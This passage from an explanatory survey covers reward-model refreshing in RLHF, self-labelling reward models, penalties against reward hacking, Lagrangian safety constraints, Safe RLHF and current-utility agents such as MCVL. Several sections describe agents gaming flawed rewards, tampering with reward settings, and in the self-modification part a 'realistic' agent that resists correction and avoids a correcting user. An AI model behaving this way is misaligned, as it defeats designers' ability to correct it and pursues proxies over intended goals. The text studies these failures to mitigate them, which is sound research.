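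Restarting the policy was also the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's last policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had lost much of their randomness. A better reward model can give a bad answer a low score, but the policy also has to produce some better answers to learn from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last policies gave steady improvement, though it didn't rescue the worst runs.

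Ackermann and colleagues continued training from the current policy without this trouble. Their KL penalty was much stronger, so their policies probably hadn't gone as far wrong before each refresh. If so, the reward model has to be refreshed before the policy collapses, because a new reward model may not be able to undo the damage.

### How soon the next refresh is due

The overoptimisation curve from the earlier worked example gives a rough deadline for refreshing the reward model. With the example's made-up constants, true reward peaks at d = 2.72, where d is measured here from the policy whose answers people compared. If the policy moves 0.01 in d at each step, the reward model needs refreshing within about 272 steps, or about 544 if the policy moves half as fast.

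Labelling takes time too, and the policy keeps moving while people work. Suppose a refresh takes L steps from sampling the answers to installing the new reward model, and the team samples new answers every I steps. Just before the next model arrives, the policy is I + L steps past the answers behind the current one. With v as the distance the policy moves per step, the condition is:

v(I + L) ≤ 2.72

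If labelling and retraining take 100 steps, the team has to sample new answers every 172 steps. If they take 300 steps, no schedule is fast enough while the policy learns at full speed, but sampling every 244 steps works at half speed. So when people can't label any faster, slowing the policy's learning can make it possible to refresh the reward model in time.

The calculation assumes that the policy moves at a constant rate, that someone knows where the peak is, and that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first one was around the starting policy. It also considers only distance, though an exploit may lie much closer than 2.72. The peak is the latest point at which to refresh the reward model, and refreshing earlier can be better. If the gains from separate stages add together, refreshing after 136 steps gives a true reward of 2.30 by step 272, compared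 with 1.36 without a refresh.

Refreshing the reward model too often can make the final policy worse. Ackermann and colleagues got a better policy by refreshing after every 100,000 answers than after every 50,000 or 25,000, and an interval of 10,000 did much worse. They suspect the critic is the cause, because it starts from scratch after each refresh and its errors stay high for roughly the first 20,000 answers. With an interval of 10,000, the policy therefore never gets accurate value estimates. Their refreshes also added no new human judgements, so there was less to gain from refreshing often.

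If this is right, the critic's learning speed sets the shortest useful interval between reward model updates, and the policy's learning speed sets the longest safe one. The critic may not need a complete reset, however, since the one in Tencent's terminal agent adapted to a new policy and a new reward after two rounds of recalibration.

### Updating after every batch

A method without a critic avoids this lower limit. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter language model answers prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, a simulated person chooses between two answers. The reward model learns from those 64 choices, and the policy then learns from the updated reward model. The simulated person is another reward model, trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model.

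Asghari and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLHF, where the reward model learns only from the starting policy's answers, and with a version that retrains both models from scratch every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Both methods that update the reward model as the policy learns did much better than ordinary RLHF. They note that retraining more often generally improves the periodic version, but soon takes too much computation.

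Earlier methods that updated both models continuously had a serious flaw. They improved for a number of batches and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to a saved policy avoided its effects, but both left the policy worse than it could have been. The remedy was a small change to the policy's learning signal:

signal = p − ½ + ε

Here p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would choose this answer over the other, and ε is a small positive number. If p is 0.8 for the better answer, that answer gets a signal of 0.3 without ε, and the worse one gets −0.3. With ε = 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the signals are 0.35 and −0.25. One plausible reason this helps is that lowering the probability of an answer raises the probability of all other text, including nonsense, and ε weakens this effect. The policy learning too fast evidently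 doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the new signal prevented it without a lower learning rate.

The best version also selected which answers to compare. It generated sixteen answers to each prompt, used 100 small networks attached to the reward model to estimate how uncertain each comparison was, and requested a choice between the pair on which the networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but this extends a fitted curve well beyond their data. The tenfold reduction also reflects the combined effect of continuous updates, the new signal and better selection of comparisons, so frequent updates account for only part of it.

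A simulated person answers immediately. With real people, L in the deadline calculation would rarely be close to zero, so a company would have to pause training after each batch or accept some lag.

### Reward models that label their own data

Some methods update the reward model without collecting new feedback from people. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy produces its answers. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group and trains the reward model to rank them in that order. To save computing time, it trains only the scoring layer and a small module that reads the hidden states. Huang and colleagues report that the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following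 instructions, rose by 5.2% to 8.0%.

The comparisons in R2M come from the reward model's own scores, so they can't show when a score is wrong. Late in training, the answers in a group become similar, and so do their scores. R2M adds a second training term to spread the scores apart. This gives the policy a clearer signal, but it also makes the reward model more confident about differences that may not matter to people.

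SAVE (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Flip Side of RLHF*) also updates the reward model at every step without human labels. It adds a learned estimate of the average score that the current policy will get on each prompt. Answers that score above this estimate count as good and the rest as bad, and training pushes the two groups' scores further apart. SAVE leaves out answers that score close to the estimate at first, then gradually includes them. If the remaining answers to a prompt are all good or all bad, it skips the prompt.

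Wang and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on six sets of comparisons with known answers. The table gives their average accuracy for two policies that supplied the training answers.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing comparisons | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring answer against lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
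| Dividing line at the group's actual average | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The gains are small, and a good part of them came from existing comparisons. The drop to about 69 matters more, because it shows that a seemingly minor choice about self-labelling can make the reward model much worse than not updating it. The version with that drop differs from SAVE mainly in using the group's actual average score instead of a learned estimate. It likely does worse because some answers nearly always fall above a group's average and some below, so the reward model learns to separate answers even when they are all equally good.

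Better reward models also led to somewhat better policies. On AlpacaEval 2, the larger policy's length-adjusted win rate was 51.7% when trained with a frozen reward model, 52.0% with R2M and 53.3% with SAVE. A new policy trained from scratch on SAVE's final reward model reached 54.2%, so restarting the policy did better than continuing to train it, as in iterated RLHF.

### A mistake that both parts share

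Self-labelling is most dangerous when the policy has found an exploit. The hospital robot's trip through the waiting room scores 0.02 more than its trip through the corridor, although staff would rate the waiting room trip far lower. A reward model that labels its own data labels the waiting room as the better route and learns to score it even higher. The policy then takes that route more often, which produces more examples with the same wrong label. SAVE would leave out such a close pair early in training but include it later.

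A few human comparisons may not break this loop. Suppose a share h of the comparisons between the two routes comes from staff, who always choose the corridor, and the reward model labels the rest in favour of the waiting room. Under the usual S-shaped curve, the retrained model gives the waiting room a lead of

log[(1 − h)/h]

If staff supply 10% of the labels, the lead is 2.2 points, and the model predicts that people would choose the waiting room 90% of the time. The lead disappears only when staff supply half the labels. Beyond that point, the model's own labels start to reinforce the correct answer. In practice, labels about other trips would also affect the result, and a designer could give human labels more weight. But the example shows how a policy and its reward model can become consistent with each other while both are wrong. Only an independent measure would then show the error.

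Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automatic tests and that human studies would give stronger evidence. Their theory has a related gap. They treat the policy as a source of hard cases that expose the reward model's errors, but the same reward model labels those cases.

### Adding penalties during training

A second model outside the loop can provide a check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen and subtracts penalties from the reward. Every five training steps, a large language model reviews 32 of the policy's answers and their scores for patterns that the reward model seems to encourage, and it can add one penalty to a list. Another language model checks every new answer against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled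 answers no longer trigger it.

They tested this on a 35-billion-parameter model in two tasks where no program can check the answers. In counselling, the score on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 with the reward model alone and fell to 3.37 by step 200. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the penalties raised the final score from 54.8 to 60.5. The habits were often harmless in a single answer, but without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

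GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so the penalties and grades could have reflected the same preferences. But the result held with a different grader, Kimi K3, which gave final scores of 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them. The penalties are still limited because they respond only to habits that have already appeared in the policy's answers.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 comparisons from the habits they had found and added them to the original 30,000. The new reward model was barely more accurate on ordinary test comparisons, scoring 78.6% against 78.5% for the old one. When they trained a policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the policy's habits were new. Part of the reason may be that the preferred answers in the added comparisons had to score well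 under the old reward model, so some of its biases could have carried over. Still, one correction was not enough, and the researchers could not have predicted that from the ordinary accuracy test.

### When a repaired reward fails again

Hand-written rewards can also be repaired during training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, collect comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and update the correction to fit those comparisons. The reference policy only needs to provide a useful contrast. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high and leaves alone the cases that the written reward already ranked correctly.

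One task is to control self-driving cars on a motorway. The written reward is average speed, and the policy learns to block the slip road so that no other cars can join. Comparing this behaviour with ordinary driving directly shows the fault in the written reward. In a simplified problem where the written reward overrates one action out of n, one such comparison is enough, while random comparisons need n/2 on average, or 50 for 100 actions.

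After two repairs, the method did much better than all the alternatives in three of four simulated tasks and matched the best of them in the traffic task. Methods that learned the whole reward from comparisons were often unstable, and sometimes got worse with more comparisons, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy. The hospital robot's policy is also this sensitive, since a correction of just over 0.02 would switch every trip from the waiting room to the corridor, and an error of that size would switch them all back. The policy may therefore need to be checked again even after a refresh that barely changes the reward model.

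Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies on the finished reward for longer than they had during the repairs. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic task and in a simulation of pandemic lockdowns. In the third task, giving insulin to patients with diabetes, performance eventually got worse. The written reward for this task put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, and with longer training the policy may have learned to exploit what remained of that fault.

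Their theory guarantees that once the best policy under the repaired reward stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. But this requires error-free comparisons that cover everything either policy might do, and training that finds the best policy exactly. Real training stops before it reaches the best policy, so a longer run can reach behaviour that no comparison covers. To train for longer than the repairs covered, an engineer would need to collect new comparisons along the way.

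## Safety constraints learned on a third timescale

Repairing a reward after the policy has exploited it means accepting some harm first. Designers who already know which harm they want to limit can state the limit separately. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, and the task becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return of the policy π, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. Suppose the hospital counts each bump into a patient as a cost of 1 and allows an average of 0.1 per trip. If every trip through the waiting room causes one bump, the robot may go that way on one trip in ten. The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't forbid any single bump.

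The usual method turns the limit into a penalty and learns the penalty's size. The policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero. The waiting room has a return of 0.86 and the corridor 0.84, so the corridor becomes the better route once λ passes 0.02. If λ starts at 0 and each update adds 0.001 times the excess cost of 0.9, this takes 23 updates. With 100 trips per update, the robot bumps into patients 2,300 times before the penalty is large enough to favor the corridor.

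### The order used in the proofs

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, added a multiplier to an actor-critic method. With v for the critic's parameters and θ for the policy's, the three updates are:

v ← v + η₃ × (temporal-difference correction for the reward minus λ times the cost)

θ ← θ + η₂ × (slope of the penalised value)

λ ← max[0, λ + η₁(J_C − d)]

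Each step size must meet the same two sum conditions as in the two-timescale theorem, and the ratios η₂/η₃ and η₁/η₂ must both go to zero. The critic therefore learns fastest, the policy next, and the multiplier slowest. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same order for a related method. In that method, the critics converge to the current policy's values, while the multiplier follows the overall trend in whether the policy can stay safe.

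Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes*, had already analysed an algorithm of this kind using the envelope theorem from economics, which explains why the multiplier's update can be so simple. In the earlier example of two firms, the leader had to allow for the follower's reaction. Here the multiplier leads and the policy follows, but they share one objective, J_R − λ(J_C − d), which the policy maximises and the multiplier minimises. When the policy is at its best response, a small change in it makes almost no difference to that objective, so the reaction term disappears. The multiplier's update therefore needs only the excess cost, J_C − d, which the agent can measure. The policy, as the follower, still needs the larger steps.

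Tessler and colleagues proved that the three parts converge with probability 1 to a policy that respects the limit. Their main assumption is that every local minimum of the discounted cost used in training is within the limit. A robot with a limit on motor force probably meets this assumption if it can always learn to use less force. If the assumption fails, the policy can get stuck above the limit at a point where no small change lowers the cost, however large λ becomes.

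Their experiments didn't strictly follow this order, because the critic's learning rate was half the policy's, though step sizes alone don't determine which part learns faster. Each change in λ also changes the critic's target, as retraining a reward model does. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) avoid this by training separate critics for reward and cost, so the algorithm can combine their predictions using the latest λ.

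### A smooth approach from the wrong side

A small example shows what the slow multiplier means for safety. Let θ be the robot's speed. Deliveries go best at a speed of 2, but the limit is 1:

maximise −½(θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1

With b and c as the learning speeds of the policy and the multiplier, and no critic errors, the updates in continuous time are:

dθ/dt = b(2 − θ − λ)

dλ/dt = c(θ − 1)

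Both rates are zero at θ = 1 and λ = 1. Training starts at θ = 1 and λ = 0, so the robot is exactly at the limit but has no penalty to keep it there. Writing x for the violation θ − 1 and combining the equations gives:

x″ + bx′ + bcx = 0

This is the equation for a weight on a damped spring. It oscillates when b² is less than 4bc, or equivalently when c exceeds b/4. A slower multiplier brings the speed back to the limit without oscillating.

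The multiplier has to rise from 0 to 1. By the second equation, it rises only by adding up violations at rate c, so the net accumulated violation is 1/c, where time spent below the limit counts as negative. The table uses b = 1, and its third column counts only the time above the limit.

| Multiplier speed c | Highest θ | Violation above the limit | Net violation | Path of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
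| 0.05 | 1.89 | 20 | 20 | returns very slowly from above |
| 0.25 | 1.74 | 4 | 4 | returns from above without swings |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.2 | 1 | small swings |
| 4 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.25 | larger swings around the limit |

At c = 0.05, the learning rates are in the order the proofs require, and the system converges smoothly. But the robot exceeds the speed limit throughout, and at time 59 it is still 0.05 over. Ordering the rates this way therefore ensures convergence but not safety during training.

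Slowing the policy doesn't fix this, because b doesn't appear in 1/c. With c = 0.25, cutting b from 1 to 0.25 lowers the robot's highest speed from 1.74 to 1.55, but the robot stays above the limit for longer, so the total violation above the limit rises from 4 to 4.8.

The same sum applies to real agents. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, the multiplier λ is its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past violations. As long as λ stays above zero, the net violation over a training run therefore equals λ's total rise divided by the step size, whatever kind of network the policy uses.

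Once c is above b/4, speeding up the multiplier further doesn't make the swings die out any faster. If the two parts instead update simultaneously in discrete steps, the swings in this example grow when the multiplier's step size is above 1. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case of an infinitely fast multiplier. It switches between zero when the cost is below the limit and its maximum when the cost is above it, because those are the best values for a fixed policy.

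The remedy there is to make the response gradual by adding a quadratic term that discourages large multipliers. In the example, a simple version sets λ to ten times the current violation. The speed then settles at 1.09 instead of 1, because the penalty applies only while the robot breaks the limit.

### Faster multipliers in simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues treated updating the multiplier as a control problem. The plain update is integral control, since it responds to the accumulated error. PID control also responds to the current error (the proportional term) and to how fast the error is changing (the derivative term). If λ in the example is 3 times the current violation plus 4 times the accumulated violation, the highest speed falls from 1.36 to 1.18, the swings disappear, and the violation above the limit falls from 0.45 to 0.25.

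The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots have to reach goals without touching hazards. With the plain update, raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they vanished, but the robots also earned less reward. On a four-legged robot, a learning rate of 0.1 sent the multiplier from one extreme to the other between updates. A rate of 0.001 with a proportional term kept the multiplier fairly steady, damped most of the swings in cost and preserved the reward. The derivative term could prevent the cost from overshooting and slow its approach to the limit.

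The right learning rate still depends on the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues found that multiplying all rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the multiplier's settings by 10. If the hospital sets the reward for a delivery at 100, λ has to reach 2 instead of 0.02, which takes more than 2,200 updates instead of 23. They scaled the policy's cost gradient to match its reward gradient, which made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

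Newer comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) measured how often robots broke the limit after first getting down to it. On two of four navigation tasks, PID control cut that rate from 45% to 17% and from 21% to 2%. On the third, the rate rose from 24% to 27%, and on the fourth, the robot never got down to the limit under PID control. The study used one PID setting, with no derivative term and a weight of 0.0001 on accumulated violations, while the plain update had a learning rate of 0.035. The PID multiplier may therefore have changed too slowly on the fourth task.

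Spoor and colleagues also trained robots with fixed multipliers and picked the best value for each task. The learned multiplier matched the best fixed one on two tasks and earned more reward on the other two. They attribute the difference to the policy having first gained reward while exceeding the limit, then later come back within it. A fixed multiplier made the robots more cautious from the start. Part of the learned multiplier's advantage may therefore come from the early violations that a safety limit is meant to prevent.

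To reduce violations, Zhang and colleagues start with a temporary limit equal to the policy's current cost and tighten it smoothly to the real one. They also estimate how the cost drifts as the policy changes, and correct the multiplier for that drift. The table shows the share of training in which a simulated racing car exceeded the real limit under each of four algorithms.

| Policy training | Plain multiplier | PID | Zhang and colleagues |
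|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |

The improvement is large for PPO and TRPO, though PPO's results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. It is small for the other two algorithms, which learn from stored experience. Even in the best result in the table, the car is over the limit for a third of its training. In a separate test with PPO, removing the gradual limit raised this share from 33% to 65%, and removing the drift estimate raised it to 54%.

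An agent can also adjust its multiplier after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) studies agents that adapt from their recent experience without changing their parameters. It uses multiplier steps as large as the maximum multiplier before scaling. In four of five environments, the average multiplier peaked within three episodes and then declined slowly. A quick response matters more after training because every episode counts as real use.

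### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models. Labellers compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. A reward model learned from the helpfulness judgements and a cost model from the harm judgements, with the cost model scoring unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Asking two questions instead of one raised agreement between labellers from 62% to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

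Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Some answers can still fail seriously while the average stays within the limit. For example, if 90% of answers score −1 and 10% score +9, the average is zero. Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3 in the second and third rounds of training, which gives some margin.

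Their multiplier changes in proportion to its own size:

log λ ← log λ + αλ(J_C − d)

Dai and colleagues say that the update rule for the penalty multiplier λ quickly reflects any change in harm, but the rule is much slower when λ is small. With their later learning rate of α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, λ takes about 7 updates to go from 1 to 2 and about 114 to go from 0.1 to 1. If λ has shrunk during a long safe period, the penalty will be slow to return when the policy starts producing a new kind of harmful answer.

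After three rounds, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found its answers more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also brought new labels and retrained reward and cost models. From the second round, the researchers also added prompts that had broken the previous model's safeguards.

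Comparing the learned multiplier with fixed penalties isolates its effect better. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less put too little emphasis on safety, and weights of 5 or more put too little on helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the learned multiplier.

The limit applies to the cost model's scores rather than to actual harm. In the last two rounds, the cost model correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe. A policy can exploit the cost model's errors as it can a reward model's, and updating the multiplier faster would not correct them.

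Later papers differ on whether to learn the multiplier during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the same update for models that also process images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

### When violations during training are unacceptable

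The simplest change is to start with a high penalty. In the speed example, the net violation is (1 − λ₀)/c, where λ₀ is the starting multiplier. Starting at λ₀ = 1 avoids any violation. With λ₀ = 2 and c = 0.25, the robot slows to 0.26 and then approaches the limit without crossing it. With c = 4, it slows only to 0.64 but then overshoots to 1.16. A slow multiplier is therefore safer when the penalty starts high, and the order in the proofs no longer conflicts with safety.

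This protection reduces reward, and nobody knows the right multiplier in advance. Spoor and colleagues found that the best value varied from task to task. The manual for OmniSafe, a software toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, warns in *Lagrangian Methods* that a high starting multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a low one to violations. Tessler and colleagues add that an agent with a large early penalty may get stuck with a policy that only avoids costs. Keeping a large penalty fixed throughout has similar problems, and *CSPO* (2026) notes that it can also make the policy's updates noisier. A high penalty can't prevent violations that the starting policy commits before its first update.

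Other methods build the limit into the task or into each policy update. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. In training data from a simulated car, its average cost was 0.22, compared with 16.65 for a plain multiplier and 13.72 for PID control, and it earned nearly as much task reward. Constrained policy optimisation restricts each update so that the new policy should stay within the limit or close to it, though Stooke and colleagues point out that simple multipliers did as well or better in an earlier comparison. Barrier methods make the penalty grow steeply as the policy nears the limit, but they usually need a safe starting policy.

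None of these methods can rule out a violation while the agent is still learning what causes one. A separate safety filter can prevent violations from hazards that designers understand well enough to describe. It checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would break a rule, such as a ban on entering the waiting room. The filter works from the first trip and doesn't depend on λ. But designers can't write a rule for every hazard, and Stooke and colleagues developed their method for cases where the agent has to learn from experience how to avoid harm.

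A hospital could use a filter for known hazards and a multiplier for the rest, but the filter can interfere with the multiplier. If the filter blocks every attempt to enter the waiting room, the robot never bumps into anyone there, the measured cost stays at zero, and λ falls. Training then does nothing to discourage these attempts, so the policy would be dangerous if the filter failed. If each blocked attempt counted as a cost, the multiplier would penalize it, and the policy itself would learn to avoid the waiting room.

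## Agents that test each update against their present values

Safety limits and filters only cover harms that designers can measure or describe. Some researchers have proposed a broader safeguard, in which an agent improves at its task as fast as it can but changes its values cautiously. Before accepting a change, the agent predicts how it would behave afterwards and judges that behaviour by its current values. Researchers call this current-utility optimisation. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's values.

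### Judging the future by present values

The idea came from theoretical work on agents that can rewrite themselves. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring asked whether various kinds of agent would choose to change their own code in ways that harm them. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* added a "delusion box", which represents any way an agent can alter its own observations. A reward-maximising agent would set the box to show the highest possible reward at every step. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

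Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggested computing utility from the agent's learned world model instead of its observations. A delivery robot would then gain nothing by showing its camera a picture of a delivered parcel, because its model would still place the parcel in the mail room. Hibbard also proved that an agent that judges changes by its present utility function will never replace that function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that basing utility on the state of the world doesn't guarantee honest observation, because some utility functions directly favour self-deception.

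*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the outcome of self-modification depends on two design choices: whether the agent judges the future by its present or its future values, and whether it foresees that changing itself will change its later actions.

| Agent | Values it judges by | Foresees changed actions? | Main risk |
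|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Adopts values that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Present | No | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Present | Yes | Resists correction |

Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program makes the replacement, because the new function would give every future a perfect score. A realistic program does not, because it would then stop trying to win, and its present values favour winning. For the same reason, it would resist designers who wanted to correct a badly chosen utility function. If its designers meant it to learn its values over time, it would prefer to modify itself to stop learning them.

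*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent design that accepts correction. In the paper's example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the mistake, and can also change the reward settings itself. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes the settings so that both objects are worth +1, then collects both. An agent that judges by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks. A third agent also judges by its present reward function, but plans as if that function will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

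The third agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the last two designs depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting people make changes.

### Testing one experience at a time

These results concern ideal agents that plan perfectly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea into a working algorithm, MCVL. It runs on top of an ordinary method that learns from a memory of past experiences, and filters which new experiences enter that memory. Each experience is a single step, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

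Suppose a faulty sensor gives the hospital robot a reward of 5 whenever it backs into its charging dock, and the robot does this once by chance. MCVL handles the experience in four steps:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If they nearly match, it stores the experience without a test. Here the prediction is 0, so the test goes ahead.
2. It makes two copies of the agent's networks. One copy trains for a set number of updates on the existing memory, and the other trains for the same number on that memory plus the new experience.
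3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's present reward model and value estimate, which stay frozen during the test.
4. It stores the experience if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

The score of a run of n steps is the predicted reward at each step plus the value estimate at the end:

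score = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

The copy that trained on the dock experience learns to back into the dock repeatedly. The frozen networks score this policy at about 0. The other copy still delivers parcels and scores 0.84, so MCVL discards the experience.

The agent's values change over time because its reward model and value estimate keep learning from every stored experience. As a safeguard, MCVL restricts which experiences can change these values, but it doesn't deliberately slow the changes. In the gridworld experiments, the reward model's learning rate was 100 times the value estimate's, and in the simulated-robot experiments it was 10 times.

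### A guarantee with a margin of 2ε

Let ε be the largest possible gap between a policy's score and its true return (its return under the reward the designers intended). Each test compares two scores, which in the worst case are off by ε in opposite directions. From this, Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL always rejects an experience that would lower the forecast policy's true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. For smaller changes, MCVL may accept or reject the experience.

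They also give a limit on ε, which holds if the test reproduces the real environment exactly and averages over enough runs:

ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

Here ε_R is the reward model's largest error and ε_Q is the value estimate's. The gridworld experiments used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. With made-up errors of ε_R = 0.01 and ε_Q = 0.5, the limit is 15.7 × 0.01 + 0.215 × 0.5, or about 0.26. The margin 2ε is then about 0.53.

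Suppose the true return is 10 for the policy trained without the experience and 9 for the policy trained with it. Even in the worst case, their scores are 9.74 and 9.26, so MCVL rejects the experience. If the second policy's true return is instead 9.6, the scores could be 9.74 and 9.86, and MCVL could store a harmful experience.

Errors in the reward model have a large effect on the margin because they can add up over all 30 steps. Raising ε_R to 0.05 widens the margin to 1.8, and MCVL might then accept the drop from 10 to 9. Both ε_R and ε_Q are maximums over every state and action, including ones the agent has never tried, where a neural network's errors can be much larger. The guarantee covers one test at a time, so small losses can still add up over many tests. In practice the margin is probably narrower than 2ε, because the same frozen networks score both policies and many of their errors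 cancel.

### Seven tasks with a false reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. In every task, the reward the agent observes differs from the intended one.

| Task | Intended goal | Flaw in the observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box upwards | +5 for pressing a cell, which leads the agent to push the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | The penalty depends on whether a supervisor is present |
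| Tomato Watering | Water the tomatoes | Stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring in diamonds, not rocks | A switch makes rocks worth +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | +50 for holding the arm in one small region |
| Ant | Run forwards | A bonus for striking the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | A bonus for dipping the front low at speed |

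They compared MCVL with the ordinary learning method it builds on, an oracle (the same method trained on the intended reward), and a policy frozen after its initial training. The ordinary method was TD3 for the robots and, for the gridworlds, DDQN, which picks the action with the highest estimated value. Each result covers ten runs.

The ordinary methods learned to exploit the flaws. MCVL's true performance ended close to the oracle's on all seven tasks, although it never received the intended reward. The frozen policy did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL's success there didn't come only from preserving its starting behaviour. On HalfCheetah, MCVL's average was slightly below the oracle's, possibly because it rejected some useful experiences.

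A second version of Box Moving tested whether MCVL was rejecting every unexpected reward. In this version, the agent could collect the +5 and still push the box upwards. MCVL accepted these experiences and learned the best policy.

Opryshko and colleagues also examined whether penalising distance from the frozen policy could have worked instead. Suppose the frozen policy earns an observed reward of 0, the oracle earns 2 at a distance of 1, and a hacking policy earns 10 at a distance of 2. The oracle beats the frozen policy only if the penalty weight is below 2, and beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 8, so no weight makes the oracle score highest. They did this calculation for the gridworlds with two ways of turning estimated values into policies and two measures of distance. In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight worked in any run. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable weight existed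 in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the method. The calculation shows which finished policy the penalty would favour, but they did not train new policies with the penalty, and training might find a different one.

### How far ahead the test has to look

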